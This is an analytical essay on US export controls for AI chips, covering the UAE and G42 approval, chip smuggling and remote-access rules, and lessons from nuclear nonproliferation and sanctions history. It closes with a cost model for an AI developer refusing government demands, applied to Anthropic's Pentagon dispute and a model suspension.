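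G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by that April date or apply for approval again. BIS did not define the phrase. If it means more than registering an American subsidiary, the UAE may have to give up some control over its leading AI company, which would be a much larger concession than removing Huawei's equipment. But the deadline lets BIS allow this approval to lapse without having to prove a breach, which it can't do with most approvals.

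Approval also doesn't free G42 from restrictions on particular uses and users. The rule BIS issued in November would still require it to get a licence to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese company. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to watch for diversion.

Breaking with China was probably necessary for the UAE to get its chips, but BIS gave several other reasons for the July rule: the UAE's role in American military operations against Iran, its export controls, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. Saudi Arabia got the same number of chips for Humain in 2025, but the July rule gave no Saudi company an exemption. A smaller state that cuts its Chinese ties is unlikely to get the UAE's terms unless it has something else to offer.

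Anthropic is not on the list of approved American companies, though any American company may apply. BIS gave no reason for the omission, and Anthropic may simply have had no plans to import chips into the UAE.

### From caps for every country to separate deals

The Biden administration had planned to set conditions worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could get practically none. Every other country was limited to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, a cap its government could double by agreeing to security standards with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips did not count towards the cap, and data-centre companies could qualify for larger amounts if they met security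 requirements.

An advantage of caps was that every country knew what it could buy and how to get more. But Germany and France were in the top tier while Poland and Switzerland were not, and American industry and foreign partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Six months later it let G42 buy up to 35,000 GB300s. Each is at least twice as powerful as an H100 by the measure used in the export rules, so G42's allowance exceeded the ordinary cap for the entire UAE.

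BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. It also ended a programme under which it could vet a foreign data centre once and then waive separate licences, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It kept the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under American control. In December 2026 an exporter needs a licence, or an exemption, to send advanced AI chips to:

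- about 40 countries that the United States already restricted, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and five more since November: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil;
- buyers in the UAE that BIS has not approved;
- companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going;
- data centres anywhere that will supply large amounts of compute to such companies.

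Since 2023, the license requirement for advanced chips has also covered Chinese companies outside China. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (Wise, 2026), the end of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement until BIS confirmed it in guidance on 31 May 2026.

Under the current system, the United States can ask each government for whatever it most wants from that government. But an importer cannot tell beforehand what will be enough, or whether a neighbour will get a better deal later, so it has a reason to hold back concessions. If the United States published a list of security requirements and the number of chips a state would get for meeting each one, more states would probably comply early.

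### Pressing an ally to restrict its own exports

Controls on chips would achieve less if China could buy the machines to make equally good chips. ASML, an important Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The United States therefore needed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales.

The Dutch restricted exports of chipmaking machines in stages. In 2019, after American pressure, they let ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China lapse. In January 2023 they agreed with the United States and Japan to restrict some older machines too, and a Dutch licence requirement took effect that September. A year later they extended it to two more models that the United States had been controlling under its own rules.

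ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could claim power over their export without Dutch consent. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials were considering using that power more broadly if allies did not tighten their controls. When the United States expanded its rules that December, it exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. By cooperating, the Dutch government kept the power to decide on ASML's exports, though in practice it had less freedom than this suggests.

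The measurable loss to ASML was small at first. China provided more than a third of its sales in 2024, partly because Chinese chipmakers were buying machines while they still could. The Dutch requirement took effect eight months after the January 2023 agreement, which gave buyers time to stockpile. An enforcer that needs an ally's help should agree with the ally on when its rules will take effect before the deal becomes public.

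Allies without such a bargaining position may have to accept the effects of an American rule. Under the November 2026 rule, factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government recognises the chips' designer as approved or authorised. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

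### How China refused

China is under the strictest American controls, but has turned down chips that the United States was willing to sell. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier rules. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. By August the government was willing to grant licences in return for 15% of the sales revenue.

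On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials still discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that they had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

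The H200 is several times faster than the H20 for training, so the January 2026 rule was a much better offer. Chinese customs officers still reportedly received instructions that month to block the chips. In late February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

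A Chinese official would have good reasons to hesitate over the American terms. The exporter has to tell the US government how the buyer protects its site and who uses the chips remotely, and some buyers need American permission to pass on a model they trained. The United States could also stop supplying chips after a Chinese company had built its data centre around them. The regulator's worry about back doors may be sincere, but it also helps the Chinese government, which wants to create demand for domestic chips.

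Huawei makes the best-known of those chips, and in September 2025 it published plans for new generations through 2028. Its chips are slower, so it connects more of them, as many as 384 in one of its systems, which uses more electricity. Huawei also depends on Chinese factories that cannot buy ASML's best machines. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips, which gives Huawei a protected market while it improves.

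Refusal hurts Chinese AI developers more than it hurts the Chinese state. Developers must work with less compute or adapt their software to chips they would not have chosen, while the state gets a domestic chip industry that Washington cannot shut down. This difference explains why some Chinese companies try to get American chips by other means.

### Smuggling and shell buyers

A smuggler usually sets up or recruits a company in a country where the chips are easier to buy. This company orders servers, gives a false end user or destination, and sends the servers on to China, often through several other firms. The manufacturer may notice nothing wrong, because its direct customer is a real company that pays on time.

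In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from market prices, resellers' claims and a few exposed deals. Even the low end implies more than small-scale smuggling.

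In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They said others in the same investigation had relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a much larger scheme, alleging that they set out dummy servers for inspectors to count while the real ones went to China. If that is true, inspectors learn very little from counting servers. It would be better for them to pick servers at random, switch them on and compare the chips' serial numbers with the sales records.

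Exporters and officials can also fail to act on a suspicion. House Democrats are seeking records on Megaspeed, a company at the centre of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, to find out whether US officials mishandled the case (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). The request doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips, but BIS included Singapore among the five countries it added in November because of the risk of diversion.

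In those five countries, buyers with an American parent are exempt if the suppliers report on the shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that reports are due monthly. BIS has also threatened to downgrade the trade status of countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia announced more safeguards of its own the week before BIS released the rule. Its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

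### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia. Egan and Heim described this gap in 2023 but opposed a complete ban on renting because they expected it to push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. They preferred checks on customers and limits on the largest users.

The November 2026 rule partly follows that advice. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard USA.

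That is small by the standards of frontier AI. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40% of that in practice, 750 of them manage 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

A company just below the threshold would therefore need over ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the main duties in California and New York begin. It could try to rent 700 chips at each of 50 sites, but BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. Training one large model across many sites requires such links, but the company could still use separate sites to answer users' questions with models it has already trained, because that work doesn't require them.

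The rule makes the supplier and the data centre responsible for checking customers. The supplier has to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The supplier must also warn the data centre that it will need a licence to start serving restricted customers above the threshold. The National Law Review points out that the licence requirement can affect chips already installed. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

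The requirement still applies when a company uses a middleman. If a Singapore start-up rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the data centre is providing compute "for" that company. But the requirement applies only if the supplier has reason to know this, and the start-up can keep its customer list private. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those on online shops and social networks, if the companies report them. But the same chips can train a chatbot at night, and the data centre's owner might not notice.

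The legal basis is also uncertain, because the rule departs from BIS's older advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes to mean that BIS thought it needed a new law. Tying the licence to the chips strengthens the legal basis more when a supplier ships them after the rule took effect than when a Malaysian operator has owned them for two years and accepts a new tenant.

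BIS may get operators to comply without winning that argument in court. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns data centres without a licence that they could face future export restrictions. An operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next chips therefore has a strong reason to obey, even if its lawyers think the rule is invalid.

BIS also claims that some earlier deals were already illegal, such as those in which a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies in that position to report themselves. This is harsh on companies that relied on its earlier advice, and may discourage others from telling BIS about borderline cases. It is also unclear how firmly Commerce will enforce the rule, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale reads this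 as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check would let an enforcer find smuggled chips without sending inspectors. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the signals travelled at most 800 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply.

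A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a poor connection. The method is too rough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, Malaysia, across the strait, though it would detect a move to China. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in Singapore could then reply in place of the missing chip.

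The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. The H200 licence terms and the UAE's exemption do not include such checks. BIS could require them in individual licences, as it already does with laboratory tests and customer lists.

Nvidia opposes compulsory controls built into its chips. It argued in August 2025 that a back door or remote off-switch would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. It also has a commercial reason to object, because buyers may prefer a chip that does not report to a foreign government, and China's regulator had just used American tracking proposals as an argument against Nvidia's H20 chip. The security objection is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check, which only requires the chip to answer a message. In December 2025, Nvidia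 was reported to have built optional software that lets customers verify where their chips are.

An optional location check helps honest data-centre owners find stolen chips, but a smuggler will leave it off. The check would be useful for enforcement only if the licence required it. A missing reply would also have to trigger an inspection and stop further shipments until the buyer explained it. Even then, the check would show only where the chip is. A company in Shanghai could use a server in Johor Bahru over the internet and the server would still pass, so BIS would also need the data centre's customer records.

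## What nuclear supply and economic sanctions show about states that refuse

Only a few governments have had to choose between accepting a supplier's conditions and going without its AI chips, nearly all in the past three years. Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear technology since the 1970s. Suppliers and allies offered reactors, fuel or military protection, and in return a state had to give up equipment that could help it build a bomb. South Korea, Taiwan and India all faced demands for more safeguards. South Korea and Taiwan eventually gave way to American pressure, while India refused and was short of fuel and technology for decades.

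### South Korea and the French plant

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. Burr (2017) recounts in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* that the United States had decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country, and Park doubted that it would defend him in a crisis. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. An American official pointed out that the plant could make 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

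The United States asked South Korea to cancel the purchase. South Korea replied in October 1975 that this was impossible, but that it would accept American inspections. It also asked why Japan could buy a much larger plant from France. The American ambassador answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

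In a secret memo that November, *Korean Reprocessing*, the State Department officials Habib and Lord (1975) recommended warning South Korea that if it went ahead, the US government would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a nuclear reactor. The officials left the military alliance out of the threat at that stage. They thought Park was partly bluffing and that he expected the Americans to back down. They also knew that French companies were offering South Korea reactors, so American companies might lose sales if the threat failed. The United States later threatened to break off the alliance, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

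One bureau in the State Department was willing to accept the plant if Americans were closely involved in running it. South Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but may still reprocess. But if South Korea had later left the treaty and sent the Americans home, it would still have had the plant.

South Korea had trouble finding another supplier because the United States had spoken to the others first. A French official said that his country would not object to a cancellation if the company selling the plant got its costs back. Canada had already used its sale of a reactor to press South Korea into ratifying the NPT. South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976 and kept its American reactor credits and the alliance. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart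 that the allies had dealt South Korea's nuclear programme a "knockout blow" (History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*). But American officials later found new reasons to worry about the country's nuclear work.

### Taiwan's broken promises

Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and in 1976 it promised to stay out of reprocessing. In January 1977 American and international inspectors found signs that Taiwan had tried to hide an exit from its research reactor's used-fuel pond, through which someone could have removed fuel rods without their knowledge. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor down and redirect its research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). By April Taiwan had closed a laboratory and stopped a project for another reactor, the Taipei Times (2007) reported from declassified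 papers. American officials had to confront Taiwan again in 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

Taiwan then tried to get within a few months of a bomb without deciding to build one, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). The United States learned about this from Chang Hsien-yi, a Taiwanese scientist secretly working for the CIA, which took him and his family out of the country in January 1988. Taiwan's president died the same month, and American officials used Chang's evidence to press the new president, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. By March Taiwan had shut a reactor and stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988, citing the *New York Times*). It also handed over its heavy water, which some reactors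 need to make plutonium from ordinary uranium.

Taiwan agreed to each American demand because it was dependent on the United States, but it then broke its promises. An enforcer should expect this from a state that is too dependent to refuse openly. The inspectors noticed the hidden exit because they were allowed into the building, but the Americans needed an insider to find the later work. A government that puts conditions on AI chips would likewise need both inspections and insiders.

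### India's refusal

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The device's plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation and left India to finish a power reactor that the two countries had been building together in Rajasthan.

In 1978 the US Congress passed a law requiring states without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to inspection before they could buy American reactor fuel. India refused. It regarded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it let five powers keep their weapons. India also complained that a 1963 contract committed the United States to fuel the Tarapur power station, near Bombay, for 30 years. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, so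 India kept the station running without accepting the condition.

Refusing still slowed India's nuclear programme. India had to develop much of its reactor technology itself. It planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000, and by 2008 many of its reactors were running well below capacity because they lacked uranium. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, since tight budgets and poor management also held the programme back.

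India tested more bombs in 1998. Ten years later, the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their demand for full inspection after it agreed to open its civilian sites, but not its military ones, to inspectors. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner, partly to counter China. A state that refuses a condition on AI chips may also hope that its supplier will one day need it for something else.

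### How often do sanctions work?

Nuclear cases make up a small part of the research on economic sanctions. In the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and judged 40 of them, about a third, to be successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the enforcer got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A case could therefore count as a success even if a military threat had also helped.

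In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. Of the rest, he argued that force had decided 18 and that the target had never conceded in eight. Another six, mostly trade disputes, did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape demanded too much by requiring sanctions to work alone, when governments usually combine them with other pressure.

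A government planning to withhold chips should care more about Elliott's question of whether adding sanctions to its other measures improves its chances. Pape's count is a useful warning to an enforcer that has only sanctions. The goal also matters. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer's group found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the enforcer wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% of the time when it wanted a new government. Requiring a state to check its data centres' customers is closer to a modest change of policy.

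### Why successful threats go uncounted

If a threat works, the enforcer never has to carry it out. A count of imposed penalties therefore has what researchers call a selection effect, because it leaves out many of the successes and includes nearly all the stubborn targets.

The table shows 100 invented threats, 60 of them against states that depend heavily on the enforcer.

| What happened | States that depend heavily on the enforcer | States that depend on it little | All |
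|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the threat | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Refused, and the enforcer backed down | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Suffered the penalty, then gave in | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Suffered the penalty and held out | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Six of the 40 imposed penalties succeeded, or 15%. If we also count threats that were never carried out, 61 of 100 succeeded. The imposed penalties look weak mainly because 32 of the 40 fell on states that had little to lose.

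The higher figure can also be misleading. If 20 of the 55 states that gave in to the threat would have dropped their plans anyway, the enforcer changed the behaviour of only 41 states. The table also omits states that never start a forbidden programme because they expect to be punished.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear programmes. He used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions much more likely. Laws of this kind could apply to any state that did certain things, including an ally, rather than only to a named country (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Miller found that states that depended on the United States became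 less likely to start nuclear programmes after that, as we would expect if the threat worked. The states that still went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little American trade or aid to lose.

Sanctions seldom stopped programmes already under way. In a later book, Miller counted three successes in 22 cases, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Miller expects a penalty to work once a programme has begun only if the state had underestimated how likely or how severe the penalty would be. This fits South Korea and Taiwan, which had started their programmes before Congress acted.

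The main difficulty with Miller's argument is that other things also changed in the 1970s. The leading exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales, so some states may have given up because they couldn't buy the equipment. More states also joined the NPT, though Miller found a similar pattern when he took membership into account. Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was holding back its own allies during the same period. American threats probably deterred some states, but it is hard to say how many.

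The enforcer also has to apply its rule even when that becomes inconvenient. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and eased its pressure on the Pakistani nuclear programme. Case-by-case chip licences allow similar exceptions.

### Threatening to abandon an ally

An ally that seeks nuclear weapons can lose military protection as well as trade. Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that promising to protect an ally may not be enough to keep it from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave. In the period he studied, 1954 to 1969, West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops but was still interested in getting its own bomb. It gave up the idea after the United States combined threats with assurances. Gerzhoy also notes that 12 of the 27 states under American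 protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

Miller (2016) praised the study in *Article Review 50* but asked how many troops, or what kind of promise, it takes to reassure an ally. He also asked why West Germany had not anticipated the pressure. One detailed case cannot answer either question, but it suggests that an ally must believe both the threat and the promise, because it has no reason to comply if it expects to be abandoned anyway. Park had started his programme because he thought the Americans might leave.

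Sanctions have the same problem. According to the think tank CNAS (2019), the United States has often kept up pressure on states after they complied, which gives the next state less reason to comply. Since the American restrictions on Nvidia's H20, chip buyers also have reason to worry that pressure will continue after they comply.

Miller thinks rewards work less well than sanctions, but Coe replies that France and Pakistan expected to get the rewards whether or not they stopped. Likewise, an offer of chips is useful only if the state believes it will not get them otherwise.

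### Power over a network hub

A government can also gain power over other states through a network that their companies all depend on, as the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Companies tend to join the network that most others already use, so business becomes concentrated in a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

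SWIFT is a Belgian company whose messaging system most banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under a European rule and American pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme three years later, though an oil embargo and other sanctions were also hurting it.

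Under this theory, an export licence for chips is mostly a chokepoint, or a way to cut off access. Rented compute offers both a chokepoint and a partial panopticon, or some ability to see what customers do. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad requires customer records, which add some of that visibility to chip exports.

Critics of such measures reply that each use encourages other states to build a substitute. Jack Lew, then US treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that too many sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. His warning fits what happened in the nuclear trade. In the early 1970s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for Western reactors, but it stopped taking new orders in 1974, and European and Soviet suppliers took much of the market. The American decision had little to do with safety, but customers still learned from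 it that they needed a second source.

Many substitutes fail, however. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, so that Europeans could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, because few businesses wanted to risk their access to the American market. China's state-backed switch to its own chips has gone further. How long this pressure works depends on how quickly a good substitute appears, so an enforcer should use it rarely and for things it really needs.

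A state under pressure may also control a supply that the other side needs. In October 2025 China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, announced broad controls on exports of these metals, which many electronics makers need. It suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States.

### What carries over to AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, replied the next month that the nuclear model would not work for AI, because AI is much harder to define and trace than uranium or plutonium. Each side is right about part of the technology, because AI chips are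 much more like nuclear equipment than AI models are.

Advanced chips have few suppliers, as reprocessing plants did. But enforcing a condition also depends on what the other suppliers do, and they have less reason to cooperate today. France had little money at stake in 1975 and agreed to give up its sale. China wants to sell its own chips and spread its models, so it gains when a state quarrels with the United States. If Coe is right that nuclear restraint needed both superpowers, American conditions on AI will be weaker until China demands similar ones.

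An ally's dependence on American protection would also give the United States leverage over AI, but a threat to withdraw that protection would be less believable than in a nuclear dispute. American officials at first left the alliance out of their threats to South Korea, even though they believed the country was working on a bomb. An ally would be even less likely to believe that they would leave it undefended over a data centre's customer records. Withholding the next delivery of chips is a more proportionate threat, and officials could carry it out.

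AI hardware becomes outdated much faster than nuclear equipment. A reprocessing plant built in 1976 could have made plutonium for decades, so stopping one sale achieved a lot. A leading AI developer needs new chips every few years, which gives its supplier regular chances to set conditions. But if the supplier withholds new chips, the developer can keep using its old ones, whereas the Tarapur reactors needed fresh fuel to keep running.

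The nuclear comparison is weakest for AI models, because they are easy to copy. Taiwan could hand over its heavy water, and American specialists could dismantle equipment, but a state that has a model's weights can delete them in front of an inspector and keep a copy on a disk. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) argues that governments cannot keep AI from spreading for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. It favors making society better able to withstand misuse. This is a strong argument against relying on denial for models that already exist. It is weaker for the newest models, which still need enormous numbers of chips, and even a delay of a year or two could give defenders time to prepare.

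There is no agreed way to inspect AI either. The IAEA counts nuclear material, and treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a state needs for a first bomb. By that measure, the French plant could have made more than enough for two bombs a year. Inspectors could count AI chips similarly, but they have no comparable number for how dangerous a model is.

Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concludes that checking large AI training runs could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements was, if governments prepare ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets and a basic inspection system that they can expand quickly. A chip supplier could start by asking for inspection rights before delivery, much as Canada got South Korea to ratify the NPT before delivering its reactor.

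## Working out what refusal will cost

A developer can put rough numbers on refusing and complying before it answers an enforcer. At its simplest, refusal pays when:

C > p × L

A developer can find the break-even chance of enforcement by dividing the cost of complying by the loss it would suffer if the enforcer carried out its threat. If complying would cost $100 million and the loss would be $400 million, refusing has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of enforcement is below 25%. A developer rarely knows the real chance, so it should calculate the break-even chance first and then ask whether the real one is likely to be higher.

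The loss has several parts:

L = (yearly income at stake × share the developer cannot replace × years it lasts) + other customers lost + legal cost + delay to research

"Other customers" are those the penalty does not cover but who leave anyway, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with the government. Legal cost includes any compensation the developer owes its customers. Research can slow if the developer loses compute, money or staff. For example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus of visa action against its employees, and Newsweek counted 219 approvals of skilled-worker (H-1B) visas for the company since fiscal year 2021. The count gives an idea of how many people such action could affect, though it is not the number who work there now, and nobody has shown that the government plans such action.

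### What a developer gains by refusing

Refusing can also bring benefits, which belong on the left side of the formula with C. A public refusal may improve the developer's reputation. On 28 February, the day after the Pentagon's deadline, Claude reached the top of Apple's ranking of free US apps, ahead of ChatGPT, according to the journalist Barbara Booth. But free downloads bring in little money at first, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from paid usage.

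Staff loyalty is harder to measure, but a developer can estimate the cost of replacing the people who would leave if it complied. In an invented example, if 20 researchers would leave and each would cost $2 million to replace, refusing would save $40 million. Managers should ask their staff before relying on such a guess.

A developer that gives in may also face more demands. If complying raises the chance of another equally costly demand by 30 percentage points, the developer should add 30% of C. In February Anthropic warned that punishing it would set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. But if Anthropic's refusal discourages such demands, other companies also benefit, although Anthropic bears the losses. The refusal also didn't protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's order four months later.

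Some drawbacks of complying have no market price, such as allowing a use of AI that the developer thinks is wrong. In that case the developer can subtract the gains from p × L and ask whether its principle is worth at least that much.

### The Pentagon contract

According to Booth, Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and the company's annual revenue run rate was about $14 billion in February 2026. Spread evenly over the contract's two years, the full amount would have been $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that run rate.

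Government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's total revenue, according to the prospectus cited in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. This contradicts *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), which said that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts.

Most of the possible loss came from other customers. The table combines invented probabilities with dollar figures that Anthropic's executives gave the court in March, as listed in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The $500 million is the yearly public-sector revenue the company expected in 2026, and the $2 billion is a low reading of "multiple billions".

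| What the Pentagon's action leads to | Assumed chance | Loss in the first year | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the contract ends | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| All public-sector business disappears | 40% | $500 million | $200 million |
| Many commercial customers leave too | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss | | | $450 million |

On these assumptions, refusing made sense if Anthropic valued its two limits, plus any gains from refusing, at more than $450 million for the year. The estimate is most sensitive to the last outcome. If that outcome and losing only the contract each have a 30% chance, the expected loss rises to $830 million.

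The company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had already adjusted his estimated cost of billions for how likely each customer was to read the ban broadly. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered Claude only when used as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Both could be right, because customers may avoid a supplier for longer and in more of their work than the law requires. A developer in this position should immediately tell its customers exactly what they may still do.

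The examples executives gave the court were much smaller than billions of dollars. One financial-technology customer cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, and another customer paused a $15 million contract. The larger sums were sales Anthropic had hoped to make, including about $180 million in disrupted talks with financial institutions and over $100 million in expected business from the partner that dropped Claude for its drug-regulator work. Some of those sales may have gone through later. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but the court did not estimate how much.

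### The suspension of Fable 5

We assume that Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in June, which is consistent with later figures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, or $46 billion annualized.

The order lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic would normally earn:

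$47 billion × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.3 billion

Anthropic kept its other models running, so it lost only a fraction of this. If a tenth of its revenue depended on Fable 5 and no customers switched to its other models, it lost about $230 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|
| A tenth of revenue depends on Fable 5, nobody moves to another Claude model, 18 days | $230 million |
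| Only 2% of revenue depends on it | $46 million |
| Every customer moves to Opus, at half the price | $115 million |
| The order lasts until 31 January 2027 | $3 billion |

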